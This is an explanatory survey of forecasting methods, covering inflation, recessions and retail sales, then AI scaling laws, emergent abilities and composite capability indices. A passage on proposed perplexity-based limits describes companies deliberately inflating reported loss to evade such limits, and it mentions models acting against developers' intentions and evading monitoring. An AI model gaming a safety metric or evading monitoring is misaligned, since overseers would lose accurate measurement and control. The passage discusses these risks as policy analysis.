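Bermingham and D'Agostino (2010), economists at the Central Bank of Ireland, reached a more favourable view of the bottom-up method in *Understanding and Forecasting Aggregate and Disaggregate Price Dynamics*. They divided US prices into 3, 15, 50 and 169 items and forecast inflation one to eight quarters ahead, for 1995 to 2009. For the euro area they used 5, 12 and 32 items and forecast one to twelve months ahead, for 2002 to 2009. Their baseline was a naive rule that inflation over the coming period will equal inflation over the past year.

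Simple equations that forecast overall US inflation directly from past inflation beat the naive rule only one quarter ahead. Forecasts built from 15 items beat it up to five quarters ahead, but splitting prices into 50 or 169 items made the forecasts worse again, especially at longer lead times. This happened because separate equations for each item missed the common movement in US prices, so their errors tended to be in the same direction. A single common factor, which works like an average of all the price changes, explained 85% of the variation in overall US inflation.

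When Bermingham and D'Agostino added the common factor to each equation, the US forecasts improved at every level of detail, and the 169-item version became the most accurate of these at most lead times. In the euro area, the factor explained only 37% of the variation in overall inflation and adding it made almost no difference, so simple equations for 32 separate items did best. Bottom-up forecasting therefore worked in both places, but with different models, and a forecaster has to choose one before seeing the results.

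Bermingham and D'Agostino suggest that Hubrich found little benefit because she had a short run of data and only five components. Espasa and Albacete also found gains in the euro area when they split prices by both country and sector. Their forecasts beat those from models of the total at every lead time from one to twelve months.

The Canadian results depend on lead time. Demers and De Champlain studied core inflation, which leaves out the eight most volatile components, from 1985 to 2003. They compared more than 200 models, using 6 or 19 components. The table compares the best component-based model with the best model of the total. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally accurate.

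| Data and lead time | Reduction in typical error | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 1 month ahead | about 9% | 7% |
| Quarterly, 1 quarter ahead | about 15% | 6% |
| Quarterly, 4 quarters ahead | almost none | 49% |

Demers and De Champlain picked the best models after seeing how all of them had performed, which probably exaggerates the gains. They also found that the two kinds of forecast made very similar errors month by month. Even with 19 components, most of the error came from surprises that neither approach could anticipate.

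In Brazil, the accuracy of inflation forecasts built up from components depended heavily on the equations used. *Forecasting inflation using disaggregates and machine learning* (Boaretto and Medeiros, 2023) compared the errors of inflation forecasts for 2014 to 2022 with those of the central bank's survey of professional forecasters. For inflation over a whole year, a simple equation based on past values had an error 1% below the survey's when applied directly to the total. Applying the same kind of equation to 19 subgroups and adding up the results gave an error 32% above the survey's. Machine learning methods designed to handle many predictors avoided most of this increase. The best bottom-up forecast, which used nine groups, had an error 10% below the survey's, and the best direct forecast had an error 8% below it.

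### Sudden shifts

In their 2011 article, Hendry and Hubrich also found that when the economy changes just as someone makes a forecast, this affects the size of the errors but not how accurate the methods are relative to one another.

Suppose that in calm times the direct method has a typical error of 0.7 points and the bottom-up method 0.9, so their mean squared errors are 0.49 and 0.81. Then average inflation unexpectedly jumps by 3 points. Both methods learned from data before the jump, so both miss it, which adds 9 (3²) to each mean squared error and raises the typical errors to 3.08 and 3.13 points. Both forecasts are now very poor, but the direct method is still more accurate, and the gap between the mean squared errors is still 0.32.

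The gap is much harder to notice after the jump, though, because the bottom-up error is less than 2% larger than the direct error, compared with 29% larger in calm times. Comparing the two methods in that one year would therefore show very little about which is better.

The result applies to a shift that no forecaster could foresee. Once new data arrive, some methods may adjust faster than others. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) argue that forecasters always work with imperfect models and data, and that occasional unexpected shifts then lead to systematic failures. They look for ways to limit the damage from these shifts.

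### Machine learning on individual prices

The surge in prices after 2020 gave researchers a large shift to study. In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the individual price quotes behind the United Kingdom's official index, tens of thousands a month from 1996 to 2024. Because products come and go, they summarised each month's prices instead of tracking single items. For each of 11 spending categories, they recorded the share of prices that had not changed, the average change among the others, and the spread of those changes. They used a machine learning method to predict overall inflation one to 24 months ahead from these 121 statistics. This is a form of mixed forecasting, because it predicts the total directly from information on the parts.

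From 2015 to 2019, the forecast from individual prices was less accurate at every lead time than a model that used only past inflation. From 2020 to 2024, it was more accurate at 23 of the 24 lead times, by up to about 40%. Neither predicted the rise in inflation in 2021 and 2022. The forecast from individual prices was better at predicting the fall that followed, while the simpler model forecast that inflation would stay high.

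Forecasters do not know in advance when detailed data will become useful. Chen and colleagues therefore combined three forecasts, based on individual prices, on other economic data and on past inflation, using an algorithm that gives more weight to whichever has recently been most accurate. The combination was about as accurate as the model based on past inflation before 2020, and its average error was 16% lower after 2020. The individual prices accounted for only part of this gain, since adding them to a combination of the other two forecasts reduced the error by 2.9% on average. One large model using all the data did much worse before 2020 and slightly worse afterwards.

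Other British studies show a similar pattern. Joseph, Potjagailo and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting UK inflation bottom up*, used twenty years of prices for individual items and found that a model based on past inflation was hard to beat overall. Their more detailed models helped most when inflation was rising, falling or extreme. Nason and Palasciano (2025) had clearer success in *Forecasting UK Consumer Price Inflation with RaGNAR*. They generated many random networks linking the price components, each month selected those that had performed best, and beat the Bank of England's published forecasts four to six months ahead.

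### Totals compared with a naive rule

Even the best of the three methods may not produce a useful forecast, because it may hardly beat a simple baseline. *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (Atkeson and Ohanian, 2001) tested models based on the Phillips curve, the idea that inflation tends to rise when unemployment is low, against the naive rule that inflation over the next year will be the same as over the past year. Over fifteen years, none of the models was more accurate than the rule, and they did no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would go up or down.

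The San Francisco Fed's *Can the Phillips Curve Help Forecast Inflation?* reports that the rule was also essentially as accurate as the Federal Reserve Board staff's forecasts between 1984 and 1996. Stock and Watson reviewed fifteen years of research on inflation forecasting and concluded that Phillips curve forecasts do not improve on good models that use only past inflation.

These results come from an unusually calm period. The naive rule works well for forecasting US inflation a year ahead after 1984, but less well for shorter lead times or earlier decades. Last year's rate was a good guide to this year's in the calm period, so inflation was easy to predict, but other methods could barely improve on the naive rule. Central banks may have contributed to this pattern. If a bank raises interest rates whenever it expects inflation to rise, it prevents many of the changes that forecasters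 could have predicted, and most of the remaining changes are surprises.

### Recessions

GDP is an even broader measure than consumer prices, and forecasters have a poor record of predicting when it will shrink. In a 2018 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined consensus forecasts, which average the predictions of many private forecasters, for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. The consensus in April of the year before had predicted only five of 153 recessions. Loungani had earlier found that forecasters predicted only two of 60 recessions in the 1990s a year ahead.

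Averaging many forecasts removes individual mistakes, but most forecasters rely on similar data and models, so they tend to miss the same shocks. An, Jalles and Loungani found that official institutions did no better than private forecasters and that the two groups' forecasts were almost identical.

Some of these misses are less serious than they look, because a forecast of the average outcome can hide the risk of a recession. Suppose a country's economy will grow by 3% in a normal year and shrink by 2% in a recession, and a forecaster correctly puts the chance of a recession at 30%. The average outcome is growth of 1.5%, so the published forecast shows no recession. But this cannot explain why forecasts remained far too optimistic during recessions. An, Jalles and Loungani found that forecasters underestimated the depth of a recession until the year was almost over. Forecasters also missed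 strong booms.

### Sales in a chain of shops

Retailers usually find total sales easier to predict than sales of single items. Product sales add up to department sales, department sales to store sales, and store sales to company sales. Managers need forecasts at each level, but forecasts made separately usually don't add up. For example, the forecasts for two stores might be 60 and 50 units, while a separate forecast for both together is 100.

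Bottom-up forecasting would keep the store forecasts of 60 and 50 and raise the total from 100 to 110. Top-down forecasting would keep the total of 100 and scale the stores down to about 55 and 45. A third approach, reconciliation, adjusts all the forecasts according to how reliable each has been. If each store forecast has a mean squared error of 50, the forecast of the total has one of 25, and the errors are independent, the best compromise is 56 and 46, with a total of 102. The forecast of the total changes less than the sum of the store forecasts because it was more reliable.

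The M5 competition, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues organised in 2020, tested forecasting methods on Walmart sales data. Entrants predicted daily sales up to 28 days ahead for 3,049 products in ten stores, and the organisers scored them at 12 levels, from single products in single stores to total sales. To make the levels comparable, they divided each forecast's typical error by the typical change in sales from one day to the next. The winning entry's scaled error was about 0.2 for total sales and about 0.9 for single products in single stores.

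The gap partly reflects random noise. A shop may sell two packets of a product one day and none the next, but these fluctuations mostly cancel out across thousands of products. The gap also partly reflects the benchmark, which predicts that each day's sales will equal the previous day's. Total sales follow a strong weekly cycle, so any method that accounts for the day of the week easily beats it. The scored days also fell in May and June 2016, an ordinary period. A shock that hit every store at once, such as the pandemic in March 2020, would have caused large errors in the total, because errors shared by all products don't cancel out.

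Most of the uncertainty in a shop's sales for one month in normal times is specific to each product, so it corresponds to the separate noise in the formula for the error of an average. The largest errors in forecasts of a year's GDP growth come from shocks that affect many industries together, as in a recession, so they correspond to the shared error.

### What carries over to AI

Statistical agencies publish weights for price indices based on household spending, which gives forecasters of those indices an advantage that forecasters of AI lack. The weights usually change gradually. In the euro area, for example, energy's weight fell by 6.5% in 1999 and rose by 3.4% the year after. AI has no equivalent of household spending to determine how much a coding test should count compared with a biology test. Epoch AI's index comes from a statistical model rather than a weighted sum, so forecasting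 it bottom-up would require predicting scores on many benchmarks and then running the model on those predictions.

The length of the data record also matters. Bermingham and D'Agostino had 36 years of quarterly US data before their first forecast. Hendry and Hubrich had only six years of monthly euro-area data, and their detailed models did badly. AI benchmarks often have even shorter histories, so a simple trend for the whole index, perhaps with one extra predictor such as computing power, is a safer starting point than a separate equation for every benchmark.

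Price categories also keep their meaning for longer than AI benchmarks do. Statistics Canada changed the weights in its basket several times between 1985 and 2003, and Demers and De Champlain had to link some new components to older ones, but rent and food remained recognisable categories throughout. Prices, unlike benchmark scores, have no upper limit.

Because AI scores mostly rise, the naive rule for inflation does not transfer directly to AI, and the comparable baseline is the recent trend. The lesson from Atkeson and Ohanian is that a forecast from a detailed model can look accurate and still add nothing to a naive rule.

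Shared shocks are the part of the economic record most likely to apply to AI. If a new training method raised scores on most benchmarks at once, direct, bottom-up and mixed forecasts would probably all be too low. A large error in that year would be weak evidence about the quality of a forecaster's method. Errors in the following months would be more informative, because some methods would adjust to the new rate of progress faster than others. The British results suggest that detailed data on components are most valuable at that stage.

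## Scaling experiments: from training loss to specific tasks

AI developers train a series of small models, measure how the results change with size, and use the pattern to predict the results of a model that costs thousands of times more to train. These experiments have produced some of the most accurate forecasts in AI, mostly of training loss.

### Training loss

Large language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 100%, 0.11 if it was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 2.30 if it was 10%.

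The training loss is the average loss over all the tokens. For the three tokens above it is (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30) ÷ 3, or about 1.03. Developers usually also compute the loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data so that a model cannot score well by memorising it.

Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. Log-perplexity is therefore the same as the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

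### The scaling law formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or computing power. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as each of these three quantities grew. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. For computing power C, the relationship was roughly:

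loss = constant × C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, cutting it by about 11%. The points form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which makes the trend easy to extrapolate.

Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted a formula with three terms:

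loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Doubling N cuts the second term by about 21%, and doubling D cuts the third by about 18%. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues also concluded that developers following the earlier results had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. A scaling law therefore describes a particular way of training and can change when training methods improve.

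The floor matters most for long extrapolations. In this invented example, the true loss is a floor of 1 plus a part that starts at 1 and shrinks by 20% with every tenfold increase in computing power. A forecaster fits a formula with no floor to the first three runs.

| Computing power | True loss | Formula with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
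| 100,000 | 1.33 | 1.22 |

The formula fits the three runs almost perfectly, but its prediction at 100,000 units of computing power is 8% too low. Extrapolating to more computing power is like forecasting inflation further ahead, because two formulas that agree within the data can give different predictions beyond it.

### The GPT-4 predictions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known demonstration of predicting a large model's loss from smaller models. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to small models trained with the same methods as GPT-4, using at most a thousandth of its computing power. The scaling law accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on code from the company's own codebase, which OpenAI had kept out of the training data.

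Before GPT-4 finished training, the researchers also registered a forecast for HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems. They set aside the 15 hardest, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and predicted how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in each group. Most of the forecasts were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Each group averaged about 25 problems, so even these forecasts were broader than a prediction about a single ability.

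The report also gave an example of a task where extrapolation failed. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time rather than by how the bet turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew larger. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

In making these forecasts, OpenAI's researchers had advantages that most AI forecasters lack. They knew how much computing power they would use, kept the training method the same, and only had to wait for the run to finish. Someone outside the company trying to predict in 2020 what loss the best model would have in 2023 would also have needed to guess the budget and the method.

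### Why the loss is so predictable

The loss averages the losses on a very large number of tokens in the evaluation text. Every token has the same weight, and the weights stay fixed as long as the text does, so the loss meets the conditions under which averaging helps forecasters most. The loss is also the quantity that forecasters have predicted best in AI, which is evidence that broad measures are easier to forecast than specific capabilities.

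But the same averaging hides detail. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a text require arithmetic, and a new model's loss on those tokens falls from 3.0 to 0.5. This large improvement lowers the overall loss by only 0.025. A forecaster could predict the overall loss almost exactly without knowing that the model had learned arithmetic. The same fall of 0.025 could also come from many tiny improvements across all kinds of text.

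Users have little interest in a low training loss. They want a model to write working software or answer medical questions, so the value of a loss forecast depends on whether anyone can use it to predict scores on such tasks.

### Smooth averages and sudden jumps

*Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022) presents results from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the first large test of how improvements in training loss translate to specific tasks. Average performance across many tasks rose smoothly with model size, but individual tasks were less regular. Those that improved gradually tended to depend on knowledge or memorisation. Others stayed flat and then improved abruptly at some size. These often involved several steps or used what the paper calls brittle metrics, which give no credit for nearly correct answers.

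In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues (2022) called such jumps emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' results. On short arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then accuracy rose sharply. If many important abilities behave like this, forecasters can't predict a jump from the earlier trend in a component, and the trend baseline will be wrong when a forecast matters most.

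Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jump often comes from how researchers score the test. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined on BIG-bench appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model ranks the correct option highest. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same answers with metrics that give partial credit, most of the curves became smooth.

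To see how a metric can create a jump, suppose an answer requires 50 independent steps and a model has the same chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 90%, the model gets the whole answer right 0.9^50 of the time, or 0.5%. If it is 99%, the model succeeds 61% of the time. In the table, the error rate per step falls steadily, halving with each new model.

| Model | Error rate per step | Whole answer correct |
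|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.5% |
| B | 5% | 8% |
| C | 2.5% | 28% |
| D | 1.25% | 53% |
| E | 0.625% | 73% |

A forecaster who looked only at the last column for models before A would have seen scores near zero. Small tests make the problem worse. If model A answers 100 questions, there is about a 60% chance that it gets none right, in which case its score would be the same as a much weaker model's. Schaeffer and colleagues also used larger test sets, and found that small models on the supposedly flat part of the curve did better than chance.

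By their argument, single abilities are more predictable in principle, because a forecaster can extrapolate the smooth quantity and convert it. But the conversion magnifies errors. Near 99% accuracy per step, if the forecast of step accuracy is off by one percentage point, the forecast for whole answers is off by about 25 to 30 points. If the forecaster expects 99% and the model reaches 98%, the predicted score is 61% and the actual score is 36%.

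The smooth metric may also fail to measure what people care about. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. The jump from 0.5% to 61% matters to a user, however gradually per-step accuracy improved. Wei and colleagues themselves noted that the loss on correct answers often improved while accuracy was still near chance. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether forecasters can find a smooth measure early enough to use it.

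The figures in the table also depend heavily on the assumption that errors at different steps are independent. A model that can notice and correct its own mistakes will do much better than the formula predicts, and a model that builds every later step on an early mistake may do worse on partial-credit measures but no worse on whole answers. Forecasting performance on a long task from its steps therefore requires estimating how the model handles its mistakes as well as how accurate it is on each step.

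### Predicting scores that researchers have not yet measured

For *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu and colleagues collected 56,143 BIG-bench results covering 313 tasks and 51 models from six families. Each record listed the model's family, its number of parameters, the task, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the score on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers hid the scores in a random tenth of the records and trained several kinds of statistical model to predict them.

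The simplest method predicted a score by adding an effect for the model to an effect for the task, so a strong model on an easy task got a high prediction. Methods that also used the number of parameters did much better. The best two, a neural network and a method that combines many decision trees, had a typical error below 0.05, or five points out of 100, and explained more than 95% of the variation in scores.

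That 95% is a skill score measured against a baseline that predicts the same average score for every model and task. This baseline is easy to beat because knowing which tasks are easy and which are nearly impossible explains much of the variation, even without knowing how scores change with model size.

The random split also made prediction easier. When the predictor had to estimate a model's score with two worked examples in the prompt, the training data often contained the same model's scores on the same task with one example and with three. Ye and colleagues therefore ran harder tests. In one, they hid every result for certain combinations of model families and tasks, and the share of the variation that the predictor explained fell from 95% to 86%. If the scores were equally spread out in both tests, the typical error rose from about five points to about eight.

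Emergent tasks were only slightly harder to predict than the others, with 94% of the variation explained compared with 95%. One group of arithmetic tasks was among the most predictable, even though BIG-bench's contributors had marked it as prone to breakthroughs. Ye and colleagues suspected that the predictor's training data included the same breakthrough in other models, or with a different number of examples, and that the predictor generalized from it. That helps a forecaster only after the breakthrough has appeared in another model.

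The predictor also did worse on larger models than on smaller ones. Forecasters of AI progress care most about models larger than any that exist, so the study's headline figure probably overstates how well the method would work for them. None of the tests involved forecasting the next generation of models from the previous one.

### Do past gains predict future gains?

An informal analysis from 2022 tested whether trends in single tasks continue as models grow, using published results from three model families, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, each of which includes models of several sizes. For each task, it compared the improvement from a small model to a medium one with the improvement from the medium model to the largest. If trends in single tasks continued, the tasks that gained most in the first step should also have gained more than average in the second. The correlation between the two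 improvements was about zero for most of the comparisons.

Critics objected that this kind of comparison was bound to find nothing. Percentage scores compress differences near 0% and 100%, where many tasks' scores fall. Scores on a task with about a hundred questions have a lot of sampling error. Models trained the same way from different random starting points would also score differently on the same task. Comparing one pair of models on 62 tasks gives something closer to one observation than to 62, because a quirk of either model affects many tasks at once.

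The author replied that pure noise should have produced a negative correlation, not zero. Suppose a task's true scores are 40%, 50% and 60% for the three models, but the test overstates the medium model's score by 5 points. The first gain appears to be 15 points and the second 5. An error in the middle score pushes the two gains in opposite directions, so in a noisy set of tasks, larger first gains should go with smaller second gains. The correlation also stayed at zero after the author converted the scores to a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

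The reply does not rule out a weak trend hidden by noise. Noise could lower the correlation while real trends raise it, leaving a result near zero. The smaller models also scored close to 25% on one of the main tests, which is the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so a gain measured from that level contains almost no information about the task. S-shaped curves would give the same result, because a task that improves quickly over a narrow range of model sizes will often be flat in one of the two steps and steep in the other.

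The informal analysis and the study by Ye and colleagues seem to contradict each other because they used different baselines. Predicting that a hard task will get a low score is a large improvement over predicting the same average score for every task. To beat a forecast that extends the recent trend, a forecaster has to predict which tasks will improve faster than others, which is much harder.

### Forecasting task scores before training

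Since 2024, developers and academic researchers have mostly forecast task performance in two steps. They fit a scaling law to a model's loss on the tokens of the task's correct answers, then fit a second curve, usually S-shaped, that converts this loss into accuracy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) used this method to forecast the score of Meta's largest Llama 3 model on a set of school science questions. The forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude in computing power and was only slightly too low.

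Akshita Bhagia, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a series of small models that together used 1% of the computing power of two target models. On four multiple-choice tests, their forecasts for both targets were within two percentage points of the actual scores. Tests whose scores fluctuated more during training were harder to forecast.

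Forecasts are weakest at the step from loss to accuracy. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) examines this step. To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model has to give the correct option a higher probability than each of the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the correct option 40% and the most tempting wrong option 35%, while a larger model gives them 45% and 48%. The larger model gives the correct option a higher probability than the small model did, but it gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, and these fluctuate much more than the probability of the right one.

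In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Chengyin Xu and colleagues (2025) grouped questions by how their difficulty changed with model size and made forecasts from only the groups that showed a usable trend. Their average error for a model with 70 billion parameters was under two points across eight benchmarks. But in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data from scaling experiments and found that a simple law relating pretraining loss to task performance fitted well in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental setting could completely change the shape of the relationship.

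The two results are compatible. Xu and colleagues chose which questions to rely on, and some errors cancel out in an average over a whole benchmark, while Lourie and colleagues asked how often one simple formula fits. A developer can often predict a multiple-choice score to within a few points if it has trained small models with the same method and checked that scores on that test change predictably with scale.

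Reinforcement learning is a larger gap. After pretraining, developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as solving mathematics problems or fixing software, and this stage now accounts for much of the difference between models. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of graphics processor time to look for predictable curves. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve, so they could forecast the later part of a run from the earlier part. The level at which the curve flattened varied considerably between training recipes, so a curve from one recipe is a poor guide to another. None of these studies covers the long software projects on which developers now test their best models.

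### Perplexity as a yardstick for pacing AI

In late 2026, the relationship between loss and ability became a policy question. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published previously unreleased losses of the company's models on a fixed set of held-out text. He proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they understand and can monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

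Such a limit works as a safety measure only if the loss is a good guide to what a model can do. Pachocki matched levels of log-perplexity with abilities, which 杨 (2026) listed in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*:

| Log-perplexity | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
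| About 0.76 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (projected) | Unknown |

Pachocki expects new abilities in the last range for which no tests exist yet. The table was drawn up after the fact, and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. The table covers only a handful of levels and one company's models, so it is hard to tell whether an ability depends on the loss or on something else that changed in the same period.

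The loss itself was difficult to forecast from its recent history. In a METR analysis of the 13 published figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A forecaster using the trend baseline in February 2026 would have expected a fall of about 0.02 over the next nine months, but the fitted line fell by about 0.12, more than half of the total fall since GPT-3.5.

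This does not contradict the GPT-4 result, because a scaling law describes how the loss changes with computing power under a given method, while the trend over time also depends on how much companies spend and which methods they invent. A developer that had run small experiments with its new method might have seen the change coming, but outsiders had no such experiments to consult.

Some of the acceleration could also be an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI acknowledged that the amount of held-out text was small, but Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely. Another concern is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 10% fewer tokens and the total loss on the file stays the same, the average loss per token rises by 11%,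 so the newer model looks worse even though it predicts the text equally well. The weights in the average stay fixed only if every model uses the same tokenizer.

Nobody knows the floor either, as Pachocki acknowledged. Near the floor, a small fall in the loss could represent a large gain in ability. If the floor were 0.50, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would close 23% of the remaining distance to it, but if it were 0.66, the same fall would close 60%. A forecaster would convert the loss into abilities very differently in these two cases, and the data so far are insufficient to tell them apart.

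Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, published Anthropic's loss curve and called the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

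For forecasters, the main limitation of the loss is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to a proposed AI speed limit, Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on a composite index of capability. GPT-4o and o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a later reasoning model, but scored only 137 against o3's 149. A limit on the loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable.

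In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on the loss. He used open-weight models, whose perplexity he could compute himself, and compared it with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models that reason before answering, scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best scores of any open-weight model, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the best score rose by 10 points in a year, scores at a fixed perplexity would rise by about 5. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit pushed them to spend more on other kinds of training.

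Kaplan expected that shift towards reinforcement learning, and thought it could make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think current pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour limiting pre-training perplexity, because they expect it to slow progress and think companies could add other limits later.

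A limit would also give companies a reason to make the loss worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give a probability of zero to any token containing that letter. Because the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, one such token in the test text would make the average loss infinite. Less obvious versions would be harder to detect, and Kaplan argued that companies could raise their reported loss with almost no harm to their models. Fixing the weights in an average therefore doesn't prevent manipulation of its components, and a scaling law fitted while developers were trying to lower the loss may not hold once they have a reason to raise it.

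Besides the loss, Kaplan proposed tracking the overall capability of the fully trained model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

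## How composite capability scores are built and how their trends have held

Tracking a finished model's overall capability requires combining its results on many tests into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a statistical model, while Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average using weights it chooses itself. Forecasters therefore predict a different quantity depending on which index they use.

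### Capability, difficulty and slope

The Epoch index borrows from item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, every AI model has a capability C, which is its index score. Every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. These three numbers give the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

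A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve from near zero to near 100%, and the benchmark's slope sets how quickly it climbs. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| Index score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
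|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to reach 145 on the index, and it reaches 150. Benchmark scores predicted from that forecast would be 10 percentage points too low on WeirdML and 24 too low on ARC-AGI. A small error in forecasting the index can therefore produce a large error on a benchmark whose score rises steeply with the index.

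### A worked example

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, but a very small case can be solved by hand. Rearranging the formula gives α × (C − D) = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The right-hand side is about 2 for a score of 88%, about 1 for 73%, 0 for 50% and about −1 for 27%.

In this invented example, model A took only an easy benchmark, model C took only a hard one, and model B took both. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. A scored 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. B scored 88%, so its capability is 2. B also scored 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts that benchmark 1 unit above B, at 3. C scored 73% on it, so C is 1 unit above the benchmark, at 4.

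| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Raw capability | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken (expected 5%) | 0 | 130 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 | 150 |
| C | not taken (expected 98%) | 73% | 4 | 170 |

A and C have no test in common, but B's two results connect them. The model also predicts how A and C would do on the tests they did not take.

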